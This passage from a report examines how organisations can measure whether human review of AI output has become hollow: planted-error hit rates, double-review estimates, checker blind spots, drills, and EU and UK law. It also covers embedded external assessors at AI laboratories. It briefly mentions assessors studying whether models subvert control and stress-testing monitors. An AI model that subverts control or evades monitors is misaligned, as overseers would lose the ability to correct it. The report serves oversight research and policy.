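Suppose two reviewers independently read the same batch of drafts. One finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂, and m errors appear on both lists. If the reviewers work independently and all errors are equally easy to find, the first reviewer should have found the same share of the second reviewer's errors as of all N errors in the batch:

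m ÷ n₂ = n₁ ÷ N, so N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30 errors. Together they have found 25 different errors, so about five remain. By this estimate, the first reviewer found 67% of the errors and the second found 50%.

With numbers this small, chance typically moves the estimate by about three errors either way. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated software inspections to compare several versions of the method. The best for deciding whether to inspect again was a correction by Chapman:

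N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

It gives 29.5 in this example. El-Emam and Laitenberger found that using it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. They also cite a review in which inspections of software code and designs found only 57% of defects on average, so many defects often remained.

The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a batch contains 40 easy errors, which each of two reviewers catches 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 38 errors and they share about 33, so the estimate is 44 errors in all. That implies the two reviewers together missed about one error, when they actually missed about 17. The large overlap is falsely reassuring because it consists almost entirely of easy errors.

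AI reviewers also have this problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors that different AI systems detected. If two systems with that correlation each caught 70 of 100 errors, they would find about 83 between them. The estimated total would be about 86, which implies three undetected errors instead of the actual 17.

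The estimate can also be too high. If three of the second reviewer's 15 findings were false alarms, the correct calculation would be 20 × 12 ÷ 10 = 24, so someone has to settle first which findings are real. Pairing a person with an AI reviewer creates a different difficulty, because the two may look for different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to files of project instructions for coding agents. The AI reviewers raised between 1% and 4% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. If a person found 20 problems and an AI system found 15, with one in common, the formula would estimate 300, mostly because the two had checked for different kinds of problem.

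The result doesn't show when these assumptions fail. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used a related method to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from every log. On a live test system, the estimate's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs that Theodoro excluded as faulty count as failures. One of the records used was the final state of the system's data. With only two logs of the agents' activity, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

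In simulations, Theodoro then made the logs a fifth more likely to lose the actions that left no trace in the final data. The interval contained the true number only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before. For the same reason, two reviewers should probably work from different evidence where possible. One might read the AI-drafted reply while the other works out the settlement from the claim file.

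Double review also takes longer as the model improves, because a batch must contain more drafts to include the same number of errors. At an error rate of 2%, a batch with 30 errors contains 1,500 drafts, and a second review of them takes 75 hours at three minutes each. The second reviewer could save time by reading a smaller random sample, but it would contain fewer errors, so the estimate would be less precise.

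### What gets through, and how much harm it does

Experts can look for escaped errors by re-examining a random sample of the drafts that reviewers accepted. In 300 accepted drafts, they would find about one error if the model had improved and about 26 if the reviewing had got worse. At 20 minutes per draft, this takes 100 hours, compared with the ten hours reviewers would spend on 200 planted errors. But the errors it finds are real, while planted errors may be unrealistic. The method is poorly suited to rare disasters because, by the rule of three, the escape rate could still be 1% even if all 300 drafts were clean.

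Complaints and appeals cost less to count but, unlike interval cancers, many insurance errors never come to light.

A simple count of escaped errors can also fall while the harm rises. Suppose 30 minor errors costing £20 each and one serious error costing £5,000 escape in one quarter, for a total of £5,600. In the next quarter, ten minor and three serious errors escape, for a total of £15,200. The count has fallen from 31 to 13, but the harm has nearly tripled. Weighting errors by severity corrects this, though with so few serious errors, one more or fewer would change the total a great deal.

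The team needs the hit rate on serious errors as well, because a better model can reduce escapes while reviewers catch a smaller share.

### Signs of why reviewers miss errors

To test whether reviewers can judge the work without AI help, Ghanem proposes measuring what share of planted errors they catch with the AI switched off. A reviewer who does well on that test but catches few errors in daily work probably needs more time or a better queue. If both results are poor, training is more likely to help. The comparison is imperfect because people try harder when they know they are being tested.

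Review time is hard to interpret until the team knows how much time a competent reviewer needs. It could find out by giving skilled reviewers drafts with known errors under different time limits and seeing when extra time stops helping them catch more errors. If that happens at two minutes, the share of reviews under two minutes is more useful than the average, which could hide many rushed reviews.

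The team can also record what reviewers think before they see the AI system's answer. Ghanem suggests tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the reviewer and the AI disagree. Tracking how often reviewers then abandon their own answer is also useful. If they do so almost every time, including when the AI's answer contains a planted error, they are adding little. A fall in disagreement is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have learned to predict its answers.

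### Checkers that miss the same things

An automated checker may do well on errors that people plant and badly on those the AI system actually makes, especially if the checker and the system come from the same model family. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a coincident-failure ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently planted errors

Suppose the AI system makes an error in 5% of drafts and the checker misses 10% of planted errors. If the checker missed the system's own errors at the same rate, 0.5% of drafts would contain an undetected error. But experts examine 1,000 drafts and find undetected errors in 15, or 1.5%. The checker is therefore missing 30% of the system's own errors, and a team that relied on planted errors alone would have underestimated the number of undetected errors by a factor of three.

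Ghanem advises reporting the ratio separately for each type of error, since a checker might be independent of the system on one type and share its blind spots on another. This takes a lot of expert labelling, because at a 5% error rate 1,000 drafts contain only about 50 errors, an average of ten for each of five types.

Human reviewers can lose their independence in the same way. If they see the AI system's reasoning first and adopt its assumptions, they may keep catching planted errors but miss mistakes that follow from those assumptions.

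### Whether an objection changes anything

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes. Suppose the insurance team's reviewers reject 80% of wrong drafts, but a quarter of the rejected drafts go out anyway because a manager overrules the reviewer or the correction arrives too late. The effective hit rate is then 80% × 75% = 60%. The team can measure this by checking, for each justified rejection, whether the final letter was corrected.

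Even an excellent measurement programme can leave a weakness in place if nobody acts on the results. GAO found in 2016 that the TSA did not require its staff to carry out national recommendations based on the covert tests, or track whether they did.

Planted errors show whether reviewers can catch individual mistakes. Gaube and colleagues treat handover, in which people take control when an AI system fails or reaches its limits, as a separate form of effective oversight. A team can test handover with a drill. Suppose it normally checks 100 of its 1,000 daily drafts at three minutes each, which takes five hours. Checking all of them would take 50 hours, or at least seven people working eight hours each. On the day of the drill, the team tries to review every draft, including some with planted errors. It records how long it takes to find the extra people, how large the backlog becomes and whether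 reviewers still catch the same share of planted errors.

Ghanem proposes a similar exercise in which a team stops a system altogether and measures how long that takes. A team that has never tried either exercise may discover during a real failure that nobody has the right password or that the former reviewers have moved to other jobs.

### The indicators together

No single row in this table is enough to distinguish efficient oversight from hollowed-out oversight. The costs assume three minutes per review, as on the insurance team, and 20 minutes per expert examination.

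| Indicator | Under efficient oversight | Under hollowed-out oversight | How it can mislead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit and false-alarm rates on planted errors and controls | Hit rate steady or rising, with few false alarms | Hit rate falls, or holds up only because reviewers reject almost everything | Planted errors are too easy, too frequent or out of date | Moderate: ten hours of review for 200 errors, plus preparing and withdrawing them |
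| Double review | Few errors estimated to remain | Many estimated to remain | Shared blind spots make the estimate too low | High when errors are rare: 75 extra hours for 1,500 drafts |
| Escaped errors, weighted by severity | Total harm steady or falling | Total harm rises, even if the count falls | A better model can hide worse reviewing | High: 100 hours for 300 accepted drafts |
| Unaided skill test | Scores hold up on the skills that review needs | Scores fall | People try harder in tests, and some skills no longer matter | Moderate: reviewers lose working time |
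| Review time against the time needed | Few reviews are too short | Many are too short | People leave files open, and experts may need less time | Low after the team has set the benchmark |
| Disagreement before seeing the AI's answer | Reviewers form their own view and defend it when it is right | First opinions are missing, or reviewers nearly always give way | Disagreement also falls when the model improves | Moderate to high: a full judgement on each sampled case |
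| Automated checker's coincident-failure ratio | Close to 1 or below | Well above 1 | An average can hide one bad type of error | High: experts must label the system's own output |
| Justified rejections that change the outcome | Nearly all | Many come too late or managers overrule them | Reviewers may stop raising objections they expect to lose | Low if records link reviews to outcomes |
| Drill in returning to full review | The team reaches full coverage in time and keeps its hit rate | Backlogs grow or reviewers rush | Managers announce the drill and choose a quiet day | Moderate: extra staff for a day |

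Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective human review, with indicators for each. Five correspond to rows in the table. The other two are that reviewers have the information they need, which an auditor can check by looking for gaps in decision records, and that they are independent of the team that builds or runs the model.

Researchers have tested only some of these indicators. The airport study gives good evidence that hit rates on planted faults predict performance on real ones, at least for baggage. Ghanem cites experiments in which people relied less on a machine when they had to form their own judgement first. Those experiments tested that way of working and did not establish that disagreement rates reveal poor reviewers. Studies of doctors and pilots have measured unaided skill but have not shown how well it predicts people's performance in reviewing AI output.

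Ghanem reports no new experiment and offers no evidence that review time, complete records, separate reporting lines or halt drills predict the share of errors that reviewers catch. One of the article's untested hypotheses is that when volume is high, auditing a sample of actions catches more errors than asking a person to approve every action. The low hit rate in the planted-command study makes this plausible, but that study did not include a sampled audit.

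An organisation can use the planted errors to test indicators that are easier to collect, such as review time. If reviewers who spend longer on a draft catch no more of the errors, review time is a poor measure for that work. If they do catch more, the team can track review time every week and plant errors less often.

### What to measure again when the model changes

A new model can lower the reviewers' hit rate even if they work exactly as before. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong amounts and 40% of missing conditions. With the old model, 80% of errors were wrong amounts, so the overall hit rate was

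80% × 90% + 20% × 40% = 80%

The new model makes fewer errors, but 80% of them are missing conditions. The hit rate falls to

20% × 90% + 80% × 40% = 50%

If the team keeps planting the old mixture of errors, it will keep measuring 80%. It also needs a fresh sample of the new model's output, with correct answers from experts, to learn how often the model errs and in what ways. For types of error that reviewers already know, the team can reuse the old hit rates and change only the weights. It has to plant any new types to measure how well reviewers catch them.

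The checks on the automated checker go out of date as well. Ghanem recommends measuring the coincident-failure ratio again whenever the system or the checker changes its model, supplier or fine-tuning. A company might upgrade both to the same new model and get better results from each, while losing much of the protection that came from their differences.

Tests of unaided skill and records of whether objections take effect should stay valid for longer, because they depend mainly on the people and the organisation. The team should repeat the drill if the new model produces much more work, since full review may need more people than the team has.

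### When the measure becomes a target

Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on projected threats. This gives screeners a reason to take the test seriously, but also a reason to look for signs of an artificial image instead of signs of a bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues identify this as a possible security problem. Reviewers of AI output could similarly learn that planted errors always involve a changed amount, and stop reading the rest of the draft.

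People can game other targets too. Reviewers with a minimum review time can leave a draft open while they do something else, and reviewers with a quota of overrides can reject sound work. Reviewers judged only on their hit rate can score well by rejecting everything, so it makes sense to plant correct drafts as well. Managers can inflate the results by planting easy errors or running the test when the office is quiet.

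Ghanem advises organisations to keep their sets of planted errors secret and change them regularly, because an adversary who learned them could prepare for them. AI checkers may need this protection as much as people do, since an error that appears in a model's training data can no longer be used to test whether the model can find it. It also helps if someone outside the review team chooses the errors, and if the team uses individual scores to train reviewers and not to decide their pay.

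Missing results deserve as much attention as bad ones. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a report whose pass rate covered only the checks that had returned a result, so checks that failed to run were left out of the total. If the insurance team plants 200 errors, records a decision on 120 and counts 96 catches, it can report a hit rate of 80%. But if reviewers never opened the other 80 drafts and those went out unread, they stopped only 48% of the errors.

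## What do laws and outside assessors require?

The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, and under European data protection law it matters whether a reviewer had real influence over a decision. Neither law requires proof that reviewers catch errors. The independent assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in late 2026 could help provide that proof, but most of their announced work concerns models and automated monitors.

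A law could demand a person's presence, their time, or evidence that they catch and correct errors. The main European and British rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Presence | Time | Proof of catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | No set amount | No, though oversight must be effective |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | No set amount | No, though involvement must be meaningful |
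| UK rules after the 2025 changes | Mostly on request | No set amount | No, though involvement must be meaningful |

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or lenders use to assess borrowers. The Act's high-risk entry for insurance covers systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so a system that drafts replies to property claims for a team to review would probably fall outside it.

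1. The first paragraph tells providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
2. The second states the purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after other safeguards.
3. The third requires measures in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.
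4. The fourth lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits and spot anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.
5. The fifth applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

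Article 26 adds that deployers must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The fourth paragraph covers much of what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs. Understanding the system and interpreting its output give epistemic access, and being able to override or stop it gives causal power. The clause on automation bias is weaker because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias. A provider might try to satisfy this with a warning in the manual, but people who know about automation bias can still accept wrong advice.

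A stricter reading, based on the word "effectively" in the first paragraph, would require providers to have evidence that typical overseers notice the system's errors in realistic conditions. The Act requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy, but not the accuracy of the people who oversee them. EU airport rules go further by requiring screeners to detect a minimum share of projected threat images.

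### A later date and missing standards

Article 14 does not apply yet. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. The law firm Cooley gives 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

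A system already on the market by the relevant date doesn't have to meet the new duties unless its design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A hospital or employer could therefore use a system for years before anyone has to show that people can oversee it.

The delay is partly about how to test compliance. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification officially recognised by the EU, is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. According to Cooley, key standards were not ready for the original deadline, which left companies unsure how to show that they complied. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* also gives the need for standards as the reason for the delay. The European standards bodies have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. If that standard requires only a stop button,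 a manual and a training record, an organisation whose human oversight has become ineffective could pass. A standard that requires a trial with planted errors would be much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

The same amendment softened a broader duty, which required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. The Commission and member states are now to support companies in building that understanding. Article 26 still requires competent overseers, but only for high-risk systems.

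### When is human involvement meaningful?

The GDPR already applies, and its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing. Such decisions are allowed if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them, or the law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

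Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection regulators, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee just click "approve". The guidelines say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts have ruled similarly. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank made the final decision on each loan, but the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

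The SCHUFA test measures how closely the human decision follows the machine's output. Like an override rate, it can't show whether agreement comes from a good model or careless reviewing. A court can ask for more, such as what the reviewer read and why they agreed, but it usually examines only a few disputed cases. Someone whose claim was wrongly refused may never learn that a machine was involved.

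### The British and American approaches

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reverses the European default by letting organisations make most significant decisions solely by automated means, provided they tell the person, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

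These rules give a company less reason to employ a reviewer in name only, because it can automate openly. But fewer people will have their case reviewed by a human before the decision takes effect. If 80 of 4,000 automated claim decisions are wrong and half of those errors favour the customer, 40 customers lose out. If a quarter of them complain, reviewers will look at only ten of the 80 errors.

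In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* in 2026. The report treats human factors as one part of monitoring, alongside others such as security and whether the system still works as intended. It describes gaps in current practice and imposes no duties. It is relevant here mainly because it shifts attention from testing before release to monitoring afterwards, when reviewers have had months to get used to a system.

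### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that such rules can make matters worse. The argument has four steps:

1. Policies assume that people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong and correct it.
2. Research finds that people often can't. They accept bad advice and sometimes override good advice.
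3. Human oversight therefore leaves many of the algorithm's harms in place.
4. The presence of a person still makes the system look safe, so agencies adopt systems they could not otherwise defend, and the blame for errors moves to front-line staff.

Later evidence supports the second step for some work. Testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and those approvals would have satisfied any rule that required only human approval. But radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial found more cancers with AI support. People's ability to do what a mandate assumes depends on the task and the design of the review. The fourth step is harder to test because researchers would need to know which systems agencies would have rejected if the law had not offered human oversight as a safeguard.

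Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirically that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need approval before adopting the system. This rule would have let Swedish screening programmes proceed after the trial, but would have blocked an agency that had only written a procedure. It would also delay useful systems, and an AI model could be replaced before a trial as long as Sweden's was finished.

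*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists roles for human decision-makers besides catching errors, including giving reasons, protecting dignity and taking responsibility. For example, a claimant whose receipts were destroyed in a burglary needs someone who can consider that explanation when the form has no place for it. A reviewer who misses many errors may still be worth having if people can appeal to them and hold them to account.

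These purposes don't necessarily require a person to approve every decision. Someone who hears appeals could serve them and would have more time for each case. Accountability also depends on control, and Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Green's proposal is compatible with a right of appeal, so the disagreement is over whether human approval should count as a safeguard before it has been tested.

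### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outsiders can see little of how AI companies oversee their own models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss much of the risk, since a model can do harm inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on procedures, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo Research is a safety evaluator that wants embedded access, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point about procedures applies to any organisation.

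In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto publication.

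METR had already tested such an arrangement. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about 15 interviews, saw internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, and took no payment. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

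Despite the redactions, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning for themselves.

An earlier review had no redactions, although its legal protection was weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but did neither. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they probably had less to reveal. A company may want to withhold more of the evidence when an assessor looks deeper.

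OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more details.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
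| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |
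| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, training transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing may appear about models used only inside the company |

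In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

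Some of the terms protect the assessors' independence. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

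### Could they detect hollowed-out oversight?

Outside assessors are best placed to detect erosion in automated monitoring. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and has a preliminary agreement to do so again. Such a test can reveal misses that don't appear in a record of past alerts. Apollo Research will look for attempted subversion during internal use, which could uncover errors that got past review.

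The announced subjects do not include the share of faults that engineers catch when they review an agent's code. METR's team at Anthropic may have enough access to measure this share if the company agrees. If a laboratory reported that its engineers catch 80% of planted faults, an assessor could check by choosing and planting 50 new ones. If the true rate were 60%, the engineers would catch about 30 instead of 40, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

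The assessor could also re-examine changes that engineers had already approved. At an hour per change, re-examining 300 changes would take each member of a six-person team about 50 hours. That is feasible even in a six-week visit, but the result would cover only the models and workload of those weeks.

Assessors will find it harder to learn whether objections change anything. If a manager overrules an engineer in conversation, the code records may show only an approval. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Without internal messages, Apollo may have no other source of evidence. Transluce faces a similar obstacle because it cannot publish about internal-only models, which may be the ones that the company's staff most need to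 oversee.

Redaction should matter less for these measurements than it did for METR's study of research speed. A hit rate would be of little use to competitors, so a company would have a weak case for hiding it. The company can still keep the planted faults confidential.

### What a disclosure rule would need to ask for

Two insurers could report identical effort while one stops far more errors than the other. In this hypothetical disclosure, the first three rows are the ones that a rule about hours and coverage would produce:

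| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts in the period | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours of human review | 200 | 200 |
| Share of drafts reviewed | 100% | 100% |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | 160 of 200 | 34 of 200 |
| Correct control drafts that reviewers rejected | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Justified rejections that changed the letter | 95% | 60% |

If the planted errors resemble real ones, insurer A stops 76% of its errors (80% × 95%) and insurer B stops about 10% (17% × 60%).

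Published proposals supply parts of such a rule. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting how an organisation arranges its oversight. The completed template would show an outsider whether anyone has the job of watching for slow declines, but insurers A and B could fill it in identically. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to track how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert control. Those figures would show whether people are moving away from oversight, but not how many errors the remaining reviewers miss. Ghanem's planted-error tests would measure that, and Green proposes that an organisation produce the evidence before it relies on the reviewers.

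A disclosure also needs to describe the test behind each figure. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly the limits of its work. A rule for deployers could borrow both ideas. It would ask:

- who chose the planted errors, and whether that person answers to the review team;
- how many errors were planted, and how many never received a decision;
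- how the hit rate differs between minor and serious errors;
- which version of the AI system was in use, and what has changed since;
- what an outside assessor asked to see and did not get.

Without these details, a company could plant 200 obvious mistakes and publish an excellent score. A legal minimum for the hit rate would give companies more reason to do this, and it would be hard to set fairly because errors may be much easier to spot in some kinds of work than in others. A rule could start by requiring disclosure and an outside check, with any minimum added only after regulators have comparable results. Asking only whether organisations use approved oversight tools would repeat the problem in UK auditing, where firms counted the use of their tools without monitoring the effect on quality.

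Small organisations can fairly object to the extra work, but it need not be prohibitive. Reviewing 200 planted errors and 200 correct controls at three minutes each would add 20 hours to each insurer's review time, an increase of a tenth. Preparing the errors would take further work. An organisation that handles only a few hundred cases a year could not plant that many errors without distorting the work. It might do better to pool its results with similar organisations, or to send its reviewers a shared test set that an outside body keeps secret.
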